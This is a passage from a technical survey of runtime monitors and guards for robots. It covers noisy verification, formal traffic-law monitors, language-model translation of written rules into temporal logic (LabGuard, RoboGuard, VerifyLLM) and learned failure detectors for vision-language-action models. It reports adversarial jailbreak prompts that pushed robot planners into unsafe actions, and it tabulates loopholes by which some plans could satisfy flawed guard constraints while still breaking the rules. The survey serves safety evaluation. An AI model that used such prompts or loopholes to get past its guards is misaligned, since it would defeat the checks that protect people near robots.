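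If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.15 m in either direction, the true distance at the closest reading was between 0.47 and 0.77 m. The true score was between −0.03 and 0.27 m, so nobody can tell from this trace whether the robot kept the rule. With this sensor, the lowest reading would have to be at least 0.65 m to show that the robot kept its distance at every reading, or below 0.35 m to prove a breach. The doubt about the 0.62 m reading remains after the run ends, unlike an inconclusive verdict that comes from seeing only part of a trace.

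The distance can also dip between readings. If a person and the arm can approach each other at up to 2 m/s, and the robot measures the distance ten times a second, the true minimum could be 0.1 m below the lowest reading even with a perfect sensor.

A single score leaves out much of what happened. A robot that comes 3 cm too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays there for a minute. Margins in different units, such as 0.12 m and 60 newtons, also can't be ranked until someone chooses a common scale, and that choice affects which rule determines the score.

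### What a monitor can conclude from faulty readings

Many monitors receive predicates such as "too close", which other software has computed from the distances. A sensor error near the threshold can then make a predicate false when it should be true. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies what a monitor can conclude when the states it receives differ from the ones that occurred. It considers four faults, in which a state goes missing, appears twice, swaps places with its neighbour or turns into a different state. Its real examples include out-of-order messages from the Mars Science Laboratory and lost data from drones.

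Any of these faults can change the verdict on the stove rule. If one "on" goes missing from the burner readings "on, on, on, off", the monitor misses a violation. The monitor raises a false alarm if the second "on" in "on, on, off" appears twice, or if the "off" in "on, on, off, on" goes missing.

Ferguson and colleagues assume that at most *l* states in a trace are corrupted, meaning replaced by different states. They prove that if the monitor records a predicate as true at *k* + *l* steps, it was really true at *k* steps or more. For example, if up to three readings may be wrong, four "too close" readings prove that the robot was too close at least once. They also show that *k* + *l* steps is the most sensitive trigger that never raises a false alarm.

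Similarly, if the monitor detects the predicate fewer than k times and at most l readings are wrong, the predicate held fewer than k + l times. With up to three wrong readings, a trace with no "too close" readings shows only that the robot was too close at no more than three steps. If even one reading might be wrong, a trace with no such readings can't prove that the robot was never too close.

Someone still has to establish the value of l, which may be large. If one reading in a thousand is wrong and the robot takes 20 readings a second, an hour's trace will contain about 72 errors. The monitor would need at least 73 "too close" readings, almost four seconds' worth, to prove that the robot really got too close at least once. A miscalibrated sensor would be worse, because it could make every reading near the threshold wrong.

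A second data channel can remove some of the doubt. Suppose a monitor receives readings of a stove's dial through two channels. One may swap a single pair of neighbouring readings, and the other may corrupt a single reading. If both channels deliver "off, low, high", Ferguson and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the first two readings are correct. The third could still be wrong, because the first channel may have swapped it with the next reading while the second channel corrupted it.

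All of these are mathematical results about sequences of states, not experiments with robots.

### Monitoring traffic law

Traffic law is a large set of written rules that already apply to every vehicle. In *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), a preprint later published in *Nature Communications*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues wrote parts of China's road traffic regulations in MTL. They identified 25 articles about driving motor vehicles and divided them into more than 90 clauses. They then wrote formulas for five articles on motorway driving and for the rules on traffic lights, lanes and right of way at intersections.

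Each formula has a *trigger*, which determines when the rule applies, and a condition to check once it does. For Article 80, on following distance, the trigger is that the car is on the main carriageway of a motorway with another vehicle ahead. The condition is

(speed > 100 km/h ∧ gap > 100 m) ∨ (speed ≤ 100 km/h ∧ gap > 50 m)

The article also allows drivers below 100 km/h to narrow the gap "appropriately". The formula keeps only the 50 m minimum.

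Other articles contain no numbers, such as the rule that a driver changing lanes must not affect vehicles travelling normally in the other lane. Yu and colleagues derived thresholds for such rules from AD4CHE, a collection of vehicle movements recorded from the air on congested Chinese motorways.

| What the formula limits | Threshold | Basis in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby vehicles during a lane change | More than 14 m | Most drivers started when the vehicle behind in the new lane was 14–20 m away, and most of those vehicles braked only gently |
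| Time to collision with nearby vehicles during a lane change | More than 2.3 s | A comparison of how long lane changes took with the time to collision with the vehicle ahead |
| Time spent on the line between lanes | At most 6 s | 99.92% of lane changes took less time |

These thresholds describe what most drivers did in heavy traffic, which is not necessarily what the law requires. Yu and colleagues then applied the thresholds to drivers from the same collection and found few lane-change violations, but thresholds chosen to fit common behaviour would tend to produce that result.

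A live monitor also needs information about what the driver intends. A car moving into the lane on its right may be changing lanes or starting to overtake illegally. Yu and colleagues designed their monitor to read the self-driving software's decisions, so that it could warn of some violations before the car commits them. But they tested it on recordings of human drivers, which don't include decisions, so they had to infer them. On the motorway, they took a sideways speed above 0.25 m/s as a decision to change lanes. If the car was also less than 20 seconds from hitting a slower vehicle ahead, they counted the manoeuvre as overtaking.

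For the intersection test, the researchers used SIND, recordings from one Chinese crossing with traffic lights. They used the road each car ended up on to determine whether its driver had decided to turn. A monitor in a moving car could not have had that information yet, so the test did not show how the monitor would perform live.

Yu and colleagues give detailed results for one extract from each collection. In 290 seconds of motorway traffic, the monitor found many violations of the speed and distance rules. Elsewhere in the same collection, one car was driving at 58 km/h in a lane with a minimum speed of 110 km/h, and another was driving 8 m behind the vehicle ahead at 70 km/h. The formulas correctly classify both as violations, but drivers in a traffic jam often can't reach the minimum speed. Yu and colleagues propose extending the method in future to cancel violations of non-mandatory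 rules when traffic conditions justify them.

In about 20 minutes at the intersection, many cars strayed from the paths the monitor checked them against. Yu and colleagues say this is because they drew each path as an exact arc with no tolerance. They also report that all the traffic-light violations involved yellow lights, but one of the cars they show from the same extract crossed the stop line on red.

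The researchers checked individual cases by replaying the scenes, but they don't report how often the monitor raised false alarms or missed violations. Their work shows that a program can apply formal traffic rules to thousands of recorded movements, but not how often a police officer or a court would agree with the verdicts.

### Connecting a monitor to a robot

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source set of software tools. ROS splits a robot's software into programs called *nodes*, which exchange messages through named channels called *topics*. A camera node might publish images on one topic while an arm controller receives commands on another. Any node can subscribe to a topic without changes to the node that publishes on it, so a monitor can run alongside the robot's policy.

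A monitor node for the kitchen rules would do four things:

1. subscribe to the topics that carry the burner's state and the distance to the nearest person;
2. combine the latest messages into a state at regular intervals;
3. pass that state to the automaton for each rule;
4. publish the verdicts on a topic of its own.

An engineer can turn the monitor into a guard by changing the topic names so that the policy's commands go to the monitor first. The monitor then forwards only the commands it permits. This adds a delay to every command, and if the monitor crashes, the arm receives no commands.

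A monitor can use only the information that nodes publish. If no node reports whether the burner is on, someone has to add either a stove sensor or a program that recognises the burner's state in camera images. Engineers don't usually have to write the checking software themselves. Ferguson and colleagues note that tools such as R2U2 and RTLola accept rules in languages similar to LTL.

The faults that Ferguson and colleagues describe can arise in ordinary ROS systems. ROS 2, the current generation, lets developers choose "best effort" delivery for a topic, which saves time by not resending lost messages. Messages on different topics can also arrive in a different order from the events they describe, so the monitor should sort them by the time of measurement. The monitor also needs a timer, because if it acts only when a message arrives, it won't detect that a burner deadline has passed when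 the burner's sensor has stopped sending.

When several robots or computers work together, sending every message to one monitor can overload the network, and the checks stop if that monitor fails. Dorosty and colleagues instead give each process its own monitor with a copy of the automaton, and the monitors exchange messages when a local change might affect the verdict. They prove that this method reports violations and satisfactions correctly, assuming the monitors share a clock and no message gets lost or corrupted.

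### What a verdict proves

A conclusive verdict follows by logic alone from the formula and the predicates recorded in the trace, so anyone who repeats the check will get the same answer. It proves whether those predicates satisfied the formula. To conclude that the robot kept or broke its rule, we also need to know that the predicates were accurate, that the formula expressed the rule, and that nobody altered the trace afterwards.

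Suppose the software records the burner as off whenever the robot issues the command to turn it off. If the gripper slips on the knob, the burner stays on and the monitor reports no violation. A sensor on the stove would reveal the error, but a more elaborate formula would not.

A trace without violations also means little if the rule never applied. A monitor can count how often each rule applied if the rules have triggers like those in Yu and colleagues' traffic formulas. If a robot never used the burner, its trace provides no evidence of how it treats the stove, whereas 500 uses without a violation provide good evidence.

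The formula can be wrong even when it looks right. In LTL, "p until q" is true immediately if q is already true, whether or not p ever was. Dorosty and colleagues' formula ¬a U (a U (b ∧ c)) is therefore satisfied as soon as both follower drones reach the destination while the leader is still on its way. The mission requires the leader to arrive too, but the monitor would report success even if the leader never did.

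## Turning written rules into checks a machine can run

Before a monitor can check a rule, someone has to write the formula. Most rules exist only as prose, in manuals, safety sheets and household instructions, and prose leaves out much of what a monitor needs. Take "no metal in a running microwave". To enforce it, a program needs three things:

- *predicates* it can evaluate, such as "the microwave contains metal", which means someone has to decide whether a china bowl with a gold rim counts;
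- a *scope*, meaning the actions to which the rule applies, which here include both putting a bowl in and pressing the start button;
- a *response*, such as logging the breach, refusing the action or taking the bowl out again.

Engineers can supply all of this by hand, as Yu and colleagues did for Chinese traffic law, but the work is slow and takes expertise. Several research groups now use language models to do the translation.

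### A laboratory rule, field by field

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory rules into guards for simulated laboratory robots. One example rule is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, releases toxic chlorine gas when mixed with hydrochloric acid. A language model converts the rule into a record with six fields.

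| Field | Value for this rule | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Which kind of check to run |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | What to track |
| Action scope | Pour, transfer, mix | When to run the check |
| Predicate | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance | What has to be true |
| Severity | High | How to log a breach |
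| Intervention | Block | What the guard does |

The sentence doesn't mention hydrochloric acid, pouring, how serious a breach is or what the robot should do about one. The translator has to add all of that, and can get any of it wrong.

An ordinary program, the compiler, then builds a monitor from the record. It uses the constraint type to choose a ready-made check from a library. For chemical incompatibility, the check looks up pairs of substances in a table. The compiler rejects any record that has missing fields, names an unregistered substance or needs a check that the library lacks. This keeps malformed rules away from the robot, but the robot has no monitor for a rejected rule until someone writes one by hand.

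The language model is not used while the robot is running. At each control step, the robot's policy proposes an action, and the guard runs every monitor that applies to that action. The monitors read the current contents, volume and temperature of each container. The guard then allows the action, modifies it (by slowing a joint, for example) or blocks it. If the arm is about to pour acid into a beaker of bleach, the guard blocks the pour. It would allow a dangerous mixture that is missing from the table, or one involving a beaker whose contents the software has recorded wrongly. These experiments did not test the second kind of mistake because they ran in a simulator, which always has a correct record of what is in each beaker.

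### What LabGuard's results measure

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts. Paraphrasing expanded these into 812 examples, which five annotators reviewed. In the main test, the translator learned from three of the four kinds of source and then translated rules from the fourth.

The translator scored 79.4 out of 100 for action scope on the F1 measure, which penalises both missing and extra actions. Only 23.1% of its predicates exactly matched the annotators'. It scored 36.7% on a measure that gives credit for partial matches, though Yang and colleagues note that this measure can still treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. Elsewhere they report lower results for a test of the same design, with 76.5 for scope and 20.4% for partial matches. The translator usually identified which actions a rule covered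 but seldom reproduced the condition to check. Yang and colleagues argue that the guards work anyway, because once the right check runs, the library and the table of substances supply much of the missing detail.

The paper's main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". In the results table, 39.5% is the rate with the same language model before it was trained on laboratory rules. Its translations were also compiled, so both figures are for robots with a guard, and only the translator differs. A simple text-matching program had a rate of 34.2%, better than the model before that training.

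The table has no row for an unguarded robot. The guard also logged the unsafe events itself in these runs, so a rule that never became a monitor could cause a breach that nobody counted. Yang and colleagues do report results without a guard for three other tests, none of which gives the missing rate:

- In a replay of 70 scripted dangerous scenarios, the scoring credited a system without monitors with catching 7. Monitors from the trained translator caught 41, and monitors built from the annotators' own records caught 54.
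- In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, violations fell from 2.8 per run without the guard to 0.6 with it.
- On ordinary laboratory tasks, they give the unguarded robot's task success but not its violations.

The replay is the most useful of these because it separates two causes of failure. The library had no suitable check for 16 of the 70 scenarios, such as those that required tracking the heat from a reaction, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. The trained system missed another 13 because of translation errors. The monitors also raised false alarms in 7 of 30 harmless scenarios, compared with 4 for monitors built from the annotators' records.

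The pouring task tells us less about translation, because a filter that limits joint positions and speeds, and doesn't depend on the translated rules, cut violations to 0.9 per run by itself. An offline checker counted the violations, but it also used compiled monitors, so it and the system being tested could miss the same violations.

On the ordinary tasks, the guard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps, and average task success did not fall on any task. These results show that the guard rarely interfered, but not that it catches breaches, because a guard that missed most of them could get the same results.

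### Constraints written from a robot's map

A laboratory rule can name its chemicals in advance, but what a rule such as "do not harm anyone" requires depends on the building and changes as people move. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025; accepted for journal publication in 2026) presents RoboGuard, a guard that writes new constraints as the robot's map changes. It works with robots that have a planner.

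The designer supplies general rules, which in the main experiments were to respect privacy, avoid harming people and stay away from hazardous areas. A language model separate from the planner reads these rules, a list of the robot's commands, and a map of regions and objects. It never sees the user's request, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule. If the map shows a person in a region called ground_21, the model might write G ¬goto(ground_21), meaning "never go to ground_21". An algorithm then compares the planner's proposal with the constraints:

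1. It converts the plan into a sequence of predicates, one for each command.
2. It joins all the constraints with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
3. It feeds the plan through the automaton.
4. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the algorithm returns the plan. Otherwise, it returns the constraints, and the robot has to do something that satisfies them.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's wishes as closely as safety allows. The published algorithm is cruder, because it discards the whole plan if a single step is forbidden. If every constraint is a prohibition, the robot can satisfy them all by standing still.

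In simulation, the researchers tested ten wordings of each of seven harmful requests in three kinds of environment, for 210 trials per condition. They used adversarial prompts designed to overcome the planner's own safeguards. The guard reduced the share of trials with unsafe behaviour from 92.3% to 2.3% and let the robot complete all ten harmless tasks. When the researchers adapted the prompts to the guard, the highest rate of unsafe behaviour was 5.2%.

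The 92.3% figure describes a worst case rather than ordinary use. When the researchers made the harmful requests directly, the unguarded planner complied in only 1.3% of trials, so the guard had little to prevent.

Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the test on a wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, with 35 harmful requests. Under adversarial prompting, the robot behaved unsafely every time without the guard and never with it. It also completed all ten harmless tasks. Even if the trials were independent, 35 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

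### What RoboGuard's theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove from three premises that RoboGuard's algorithm always provides a safe plan, "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes.

Every plan corresponds to exactly one formula by design, because the predicates are the robot's own commands applied to places and objects on its map.

A formula is *co-safe* if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, a finite beginning that is enough to confirm the formula. Like the distance rule, "never go to ground_21" has no good prefix in standard LTL, because the robot could always go there later. The premise that the plan and the constraints are finite, and therefore co-safe, makes sense if "never" means "at no point in this plan". The guarantee then covers one plan at a time, so the guard has to check again whenever the robot replans.

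**The algorithm is a special case of an older method for resolving conflicts between specifications.** That method has been proven to return a result that always satisfies the safety specification and follows the proposed plan if it can. It requires that some plan can satisfy all the constraints, so if the language model wrote two that contradict each other, there would be no safe plan to return.

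Together, these premises show that the result satisfies the constraints the language model wrote, but not that those constraints express the designer's rules. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the remaining failures to missing or inappropriate constraints. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

In one experiment, stopping the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote its constraints raised the rate of unsafe behaviour from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making its output more random raised the rate to 25.7%. All three versions used the same algorithm, so the theorem applied equally to each, despite their different rates of unsafe behaviour.

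The paper also includes a set of constraints from one trial. The guard correctly rejected that trial's plan, but read literally, the formulas could be satisfied by other plans that break the rules.

| Constraint | Model's stated reason | A plan that would still satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬goto(ground_21) | A person is there | Use the robot's "map region" command, which also drives to the region |
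| G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)) | The robot must not block the doorway, so it must leave immediately | Drive to the doorway, then stay there while answering the user |
| G ¬goto(construction_1) | Construction zones are hazardous | Drive to construction_area_1, if that is the region's real name |

The first two constraints restrict the robot's commands, but the rules are about where the robot is. "goto(doorway_1)" becomes false as soon as the robot issues any other command, even if it has not moved. The formula also requires the robot to leave "eventually", although the model wrote "immediately" in its explanation. In the third row, the model may simply have got the name wrong, since the area is named construction_area_1 in another constraint from the same set. That constraint kept the robot out, but only because a person was standing there.

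The guarantee also depends on the map. If the robot hasn't detected a person, the model has no basis for writing a constraint about them. In a physical trial, the map started with no people on it, so the guard allowed the robot to explore. The guard added a constraint once the robot found someone.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) also uses temporal logic to check plans before execution, but a language model judges the plan. The model first translates the task description into an LTL formula. For each action in the plan, it then considers the formula's predicates and up to five actions on either side, and decides whether to keep the action, remove it, move it or add a missing step before it.

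VerifyLLM uses a conventional tool called Spot only to check whether the formula is well formed, and no program tests whether the plan satisfies the formula. RoboGuard also uses Spot, but there the software runs the plan through an automaton.

The formula can also be too weak to help. For the task "heat water, add tea, serve", Grigorev and colleagues give

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

This requires all three actions but allows them in any order. A robot could serve an empty cup, then heat the water, and still satisfy it.

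The researchers had the system correct plans for simulated household activities, then compared the results with reference plans. With a Claude model as the checker, errors in the order of actions fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan. They fell to 9.8 without the translation into logic, so nearly all of the improvement came from the language model's reading of the plan. Corrected plans still lacked about ten of the reference actions on average, almost the same number as before correction. Some differences from a reference plan may be harmless, since a task such as making tea can be done in more than one way, but passing this check shows only that a language model judged the plan acceptable.

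### How translations go wrong

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from software documents, five times each. None of the requirements was specifically about robots. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The researchers examined the incorrect formulas by hand and counted the errors, some of which occurred together:

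- 32 formulas left out part of the requirement;
- 29 had a badly formed predicate;
- 23 could be true even when the requirement was broken;
- 18 lacked an expected temporal operator.

A formula that stays true when the rule is broken is especially dangerous, because the monitor will run normally and never report that kind of breach. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. The models often wrote a formula that permits the override when neither condition applies but does not forbid it when one does.

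The same mistake is easy to make with a kitchen rule such as "the microwave may run, except when it contains metal". If the rule is written as G(¬metal → permitted), the "if" part is false when there is metal inside, so the formula is true whether or not the guard permits the microwave to run. The correct formula is G(metal → ¬permitted).

Newcomb and Ochoa let the models invent their own predicates. A robot's monitor can use only predicates that the robot's software computes, so the translator has to match the words of a rule to existing names. This is called *grounding*, and it is much harder. In a test reported in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o was given the permitted names and five examples. 78% of its formulas were well-formed, but only 15% had the right meaning, compared with 28% for the system the paper proposes. GPT-4o's most common error was to use names that did not match the ones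 supplied, or to invent new ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tests whether systems get a rule's logic right separately from grounding, which means matching the rule's phrases to the robot's own names. The rules covered a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. In the warehouse, for example, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass). With placeholders in place of such phrases, the best system got the logic right every time. When language models had to do the grounding, the best result was 82% of phrases for search and rescue but only 34% for the warehouse, which has far more kinds of object. With all the steps combined, the best system translated between 46% and 60% of rules correctly, depending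 on the setting.

### Who checks the translation

Suppose a translator turns the stove rule, "off within two steps", into G(on → F ¬on). This formula means that whenever the burner is on, it will eventually be off. The two-step deadline is missing. Someone might notice this error in three ways.

*Schema validation* means checking automatically that a translation has the required form and uses only known names. LabGuard's compiler does this, and a similar check against RoboGuard's map would reveal whether construction_1 exists. Schema validation would not catch the mistake in the stove rule, because the formula is well formed and "on" is a known predicate.

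A person could read the formula instead. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this, using a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The 62 participants saw sets of constraints and judged whether every plan that satisfied them would win the game. They chose between three answers and were right 45% of the time. They did well when the constraints guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when the constraints allowed the team to lose. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but were also prone to overconfidence.

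A reviewer of the stove rule might do better than 45%, because comparing a formula with a sentence is easier than deciding whether constraints guarantee a win. But the participants' bias towards approval is a problem for any reviewer looking for rules that permit too much. For example, "Whenever the burner is on, it will eventually be off" sounds sensible, but it sets no limit on how long the burner can stay on.

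The third method is to run the formula on traces for which someone has already decided the right answer. If the last recorded state persists, the two versions of the stove rule give these verdicts:

| Burner readings | Correct rule | Rule without the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| on, off | Kept | Kept |
| on, on, on, on | Broken | Broken |
| on, on, on, off | Broken | Kept |

Only the last trace exposes the error. A tester who tried just an obviously good run and an obviously bad one would have approved the wrong formula, so the test set also needs near misses.

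For each rule, English and colleagues supplied one trace that keeps it and one that breaks it. For the best system in the warehouse setting, 71% of the formulas accepted the trace that keeps the rule and 75% rejected the trace that breaks it, but only 46% did both. The share of fully correct formulas was also 46%, and the two shares were equal or nearly equal for the other systems and settings. The researchers conclude that traces can be used in place of a correct reference formula. However, all their rules came from 43 templates with matching traces, and real rules may need more than two traces each.

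Tests on known violations can also reveal gaps unrelated to translation. For example, LabGuard's replay revealed 16 scenarios that no available check could detect. Such tests cover only the violations that someone thought to include.

A laboratory can do all of this before its robot starts work, because LabGuard translates each rule once. RoboGuard writes new constraints while the robot is moving, which leaves no time for a person to read them. Software could still check every name in them against the map and confirm that they reject a few plans known to be bad, such as driving to each region where the map shows a person.

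## Learned detectors that warn of failure

A monitor for the stove rule only needs to know whether the burner is on at each step. Many failures that occur when a VLA moves a pot have no such simple predicate. For example, the gripper may close a centimetre short of the handle, or the arm may stop halfway and hover. Neither the VLA's output nor any kitchen sensor reports that the gripper is about to miss the handle. An engineer could write a predicate for each failure, but would have to anticipate the failures in every task a user might request.

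A *learned failure detector* is a program that uses past runs to estimate whether the current run will fail. At each step, it computes a *failure score* and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. An alarm shows only that the run resembles earlier runs that failed, so it is weaker evidence than a violated formula, which proves that the recorded predicates broke a rule.

### Signals of trouble

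Some detectors look for disagreement among the actions a VLA might take. Many VLAs choose actions partly at random, so software can draw ten actions for the same situation and measure how much they vary. STAC instead compares successive predictions. A VLA such as π0 might predict its next 50 actions, carry out five and predict again, so most of the second prediction covers the same moments as the first. If the overlapping parts differ sharply, the VLA may have become unstable. The original version of STAC draws 256 samples each time, which is slow with a large VLA.

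STAC is half of the Sentinel system (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The other half uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress on its task. The two halves can catch different failures. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes robots that repeat the same unsuccessful grasp. Their successive predictions agree closely, so a consistency check would miss the failure, but a vision-language model could detect from the video that the object hasn't moved. Running such a model at every step takes a lot of computation, and it can usually detect failures only once they are visible.

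Other detectors warn of failure when the robot's observations are unfamiliar. According to the summary in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), FIPER (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the robot's data is from the data of successful runs and combines this with the uncertainty of the predicted actions. Unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of failure when a user asks for something new, because the scene then looks unfamiliar even if the robot is doing well.

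A detector can also read the VLA's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it turns an image and an instruction into an action. A failure detector checks these only for signs that the run is going wrong, whereas some researchers search them for particular concepts.

### From activations to a score

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built a detector of this kind, also called SAFE, and tested it on tasks that were absent from its training data. At each decision, SAFE combines the activations of the VLA's last layer into one list of numbers, eₜ. A small network g turns that list into a single number, and a function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

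sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

For example, if each step adds 0.1 while the robot carries a pot normally, the score is 2 after 20 steps. If the robot then drops the pot and each later step adds 0.8, the score reaches 6 five steps later, compared with 2.5 in a run that stayed normal. A second version of SAFE replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

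To train the first version, Gu and colleagues recorded whether each run succeeded and minimised

L = Σᵢ [ yᵢ Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sₜ ]

where yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it succeeded. The first part is small when failed runs score close to t, the highest possible total after t steps. The second part is small when successful runs score close to zero. Training takes less than a minute, and computing a score takes under a millisecond.

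Plots of the activations suggested that such a detector might work on new tasks. When π0-FAST failed at different simulated tasks, its activations fell in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one run, the activations entered this zone after the robot dropped a pot. But the failures of another policy, OpenVLA, formed many small clusters, and plots from a physical robot showed no clear separation between success and failure.

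### How well SAFE separates failures from successes

In simulation, Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs on ten long LIBERO tasks and a reimplementation of π0 on eight tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. On a physical Franka arm, they tested π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. In every setting, they kept roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks out of training.

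They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The averages below are for simulation.

| What the detector uses | Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the VLA gave to its chosen outputs | Best of four measures | 55.8% | 61.6% |
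| Agreement between successive predictions | STAC, with ten samples | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | Total variation | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Distance from the activations of earlier runs | Nearest neighbours | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Activations, read by a trained network | SAFE, running total | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The averages for output probabilities and STAC cover fewer settings, because those methods don't work with every VLA. SAFE did better than a simple comparison with stored activations only on new tasks. Drawing ten samples made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

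On the physical arm, no method scored above 64% on new tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that these tasks were more varied, so the arm failed in more varied ways. A household robot would face even more variety.

Simulation can also make a detector seem better than it is. A LIBERO run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would get a perfect score. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by scoring all runs of a task at the length of that task's shortest run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues later found that a step count alone reached an AUC of 100% in their own LIBERO data. Once they controlled for run length, the AUC fell from 98% to 64% for a monitor that measured the time since the arm last moved appreciably.

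### Choosing a threshold

To turn a score into an alarm, someone must choose a threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing one that limits false alarms. In its simplest version for robots, an engineer collects successful runs that were not used in training and records the highest score in each. With 99 such runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 95th smallest of those 99 scores.

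This works because, if a new successful run resembles the other 99, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the peaks are ranked from lowest to highest. The new run sets off an alarm only if its peak is above the threshold, which means it ranks from 96 to 100, and the probability of that is 5 in 100.

For n calibration runs and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

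k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, no recorded peak is high enough, so a 5% target needs at least 19 successful runs. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had only 12 to 14 for each test on a physical robot, and could not set a target much below 7%.

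SAFE uses *functional conformal prediction*, in which the threshold changes during the run. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin. A fixed threshold works poorly when the score is a running total, because the total rises even in a normal run. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at the end of a run would miss problems near the beginning.

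Here, "resembles" means that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, so any order of the 100 runs is as likely as any other. If someone calibrates a detector on pouring water and then asks the robot to fold a towel, the towel runs may all have higher scores, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

### What the false-alarm limit leaves out

The calculation uses no failed runs, so the limit doesn't restrict how many failures the detector can miss. A detector that scored every run at random would meet the limit. With a 5% target, it would raise an alarm in about 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failed ones, so it would miss about 95% of failures.

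The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs that an engineer might have collected. Even if the runs were exchangeable, the true rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of sets of 99 runs.

The limit on false alarms often fails on new tasks. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, false alarms exceeded the target in three of five settings. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues trained their own version of SAFE for another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. They chose a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

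### Limits on missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues designed a detector called VLA-TuG to limit both kinds of error. Like the second version of SAFE, it feeds a VLA's activations to an LSTM. It also predicts the type of failure. The researchers released 3,180 annotated episodes from simulation for training and testing such detectors, and also ran trials on a physical arm.

A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, annotated the video of each failed episode with what went wrong and when. The failure time is the earliest point at which the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. The annotations cost less than $50 in total. An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than the failure time, so the number of early alarms depends on Gemini's judgement.

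VLA-TuG sets its threshold with a method called *Learn-then-Test*. An engineer specifies a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch early. The method accepts a candidate threshold only if the calibration runs provide enough evidence that it meets both targets. This gives 90% confidence that an accepted threshold will meet both targets on runs like the calibration runs. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold, and the engineer knows before deployment that the detector cannot support those targets.

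Podolinsky and colleagues report that the error limits held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives. The 86% refers only to the limit on false alarms, and only to cases where Learn-then-Test returned a threshold. They repeated the experiment 14 times with different divisions of the data. With a false-alarm target of 15%, the results on unseen tasks were:

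| | Learn-then-Test | Conformal, fixed threshold | Conformal, changing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Repetitions that met the false-alarm target | 6 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Average false-alarm rate | 9.8% | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| Average share of failures caught early | 27.1% | 50.7% | 32.8% |

"At most 21%" does not hold for both alternatives even here, because four of 14 is 29%. The fixed conformal threshold met a 10% target in half of the repetitions, while Learn-then-Test never returned a threshold at that target. Learn-then-Test did better at 15% partly because it is cautious. It gave no threshold in the seven repetitions with the weakest evidence, and in the others it caught barely half as many failures early as the fixed conformal threshold did.

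The limit on missed failures in the same test was also modest, as Learn-then-Test was meant to guarantee only that the detector would catch 15% of failures early. The detector met that target in five of seven repetitions on unseen tasks. On held-out runs of familiar tasks, it met both targets in every repetition that had a threshold.

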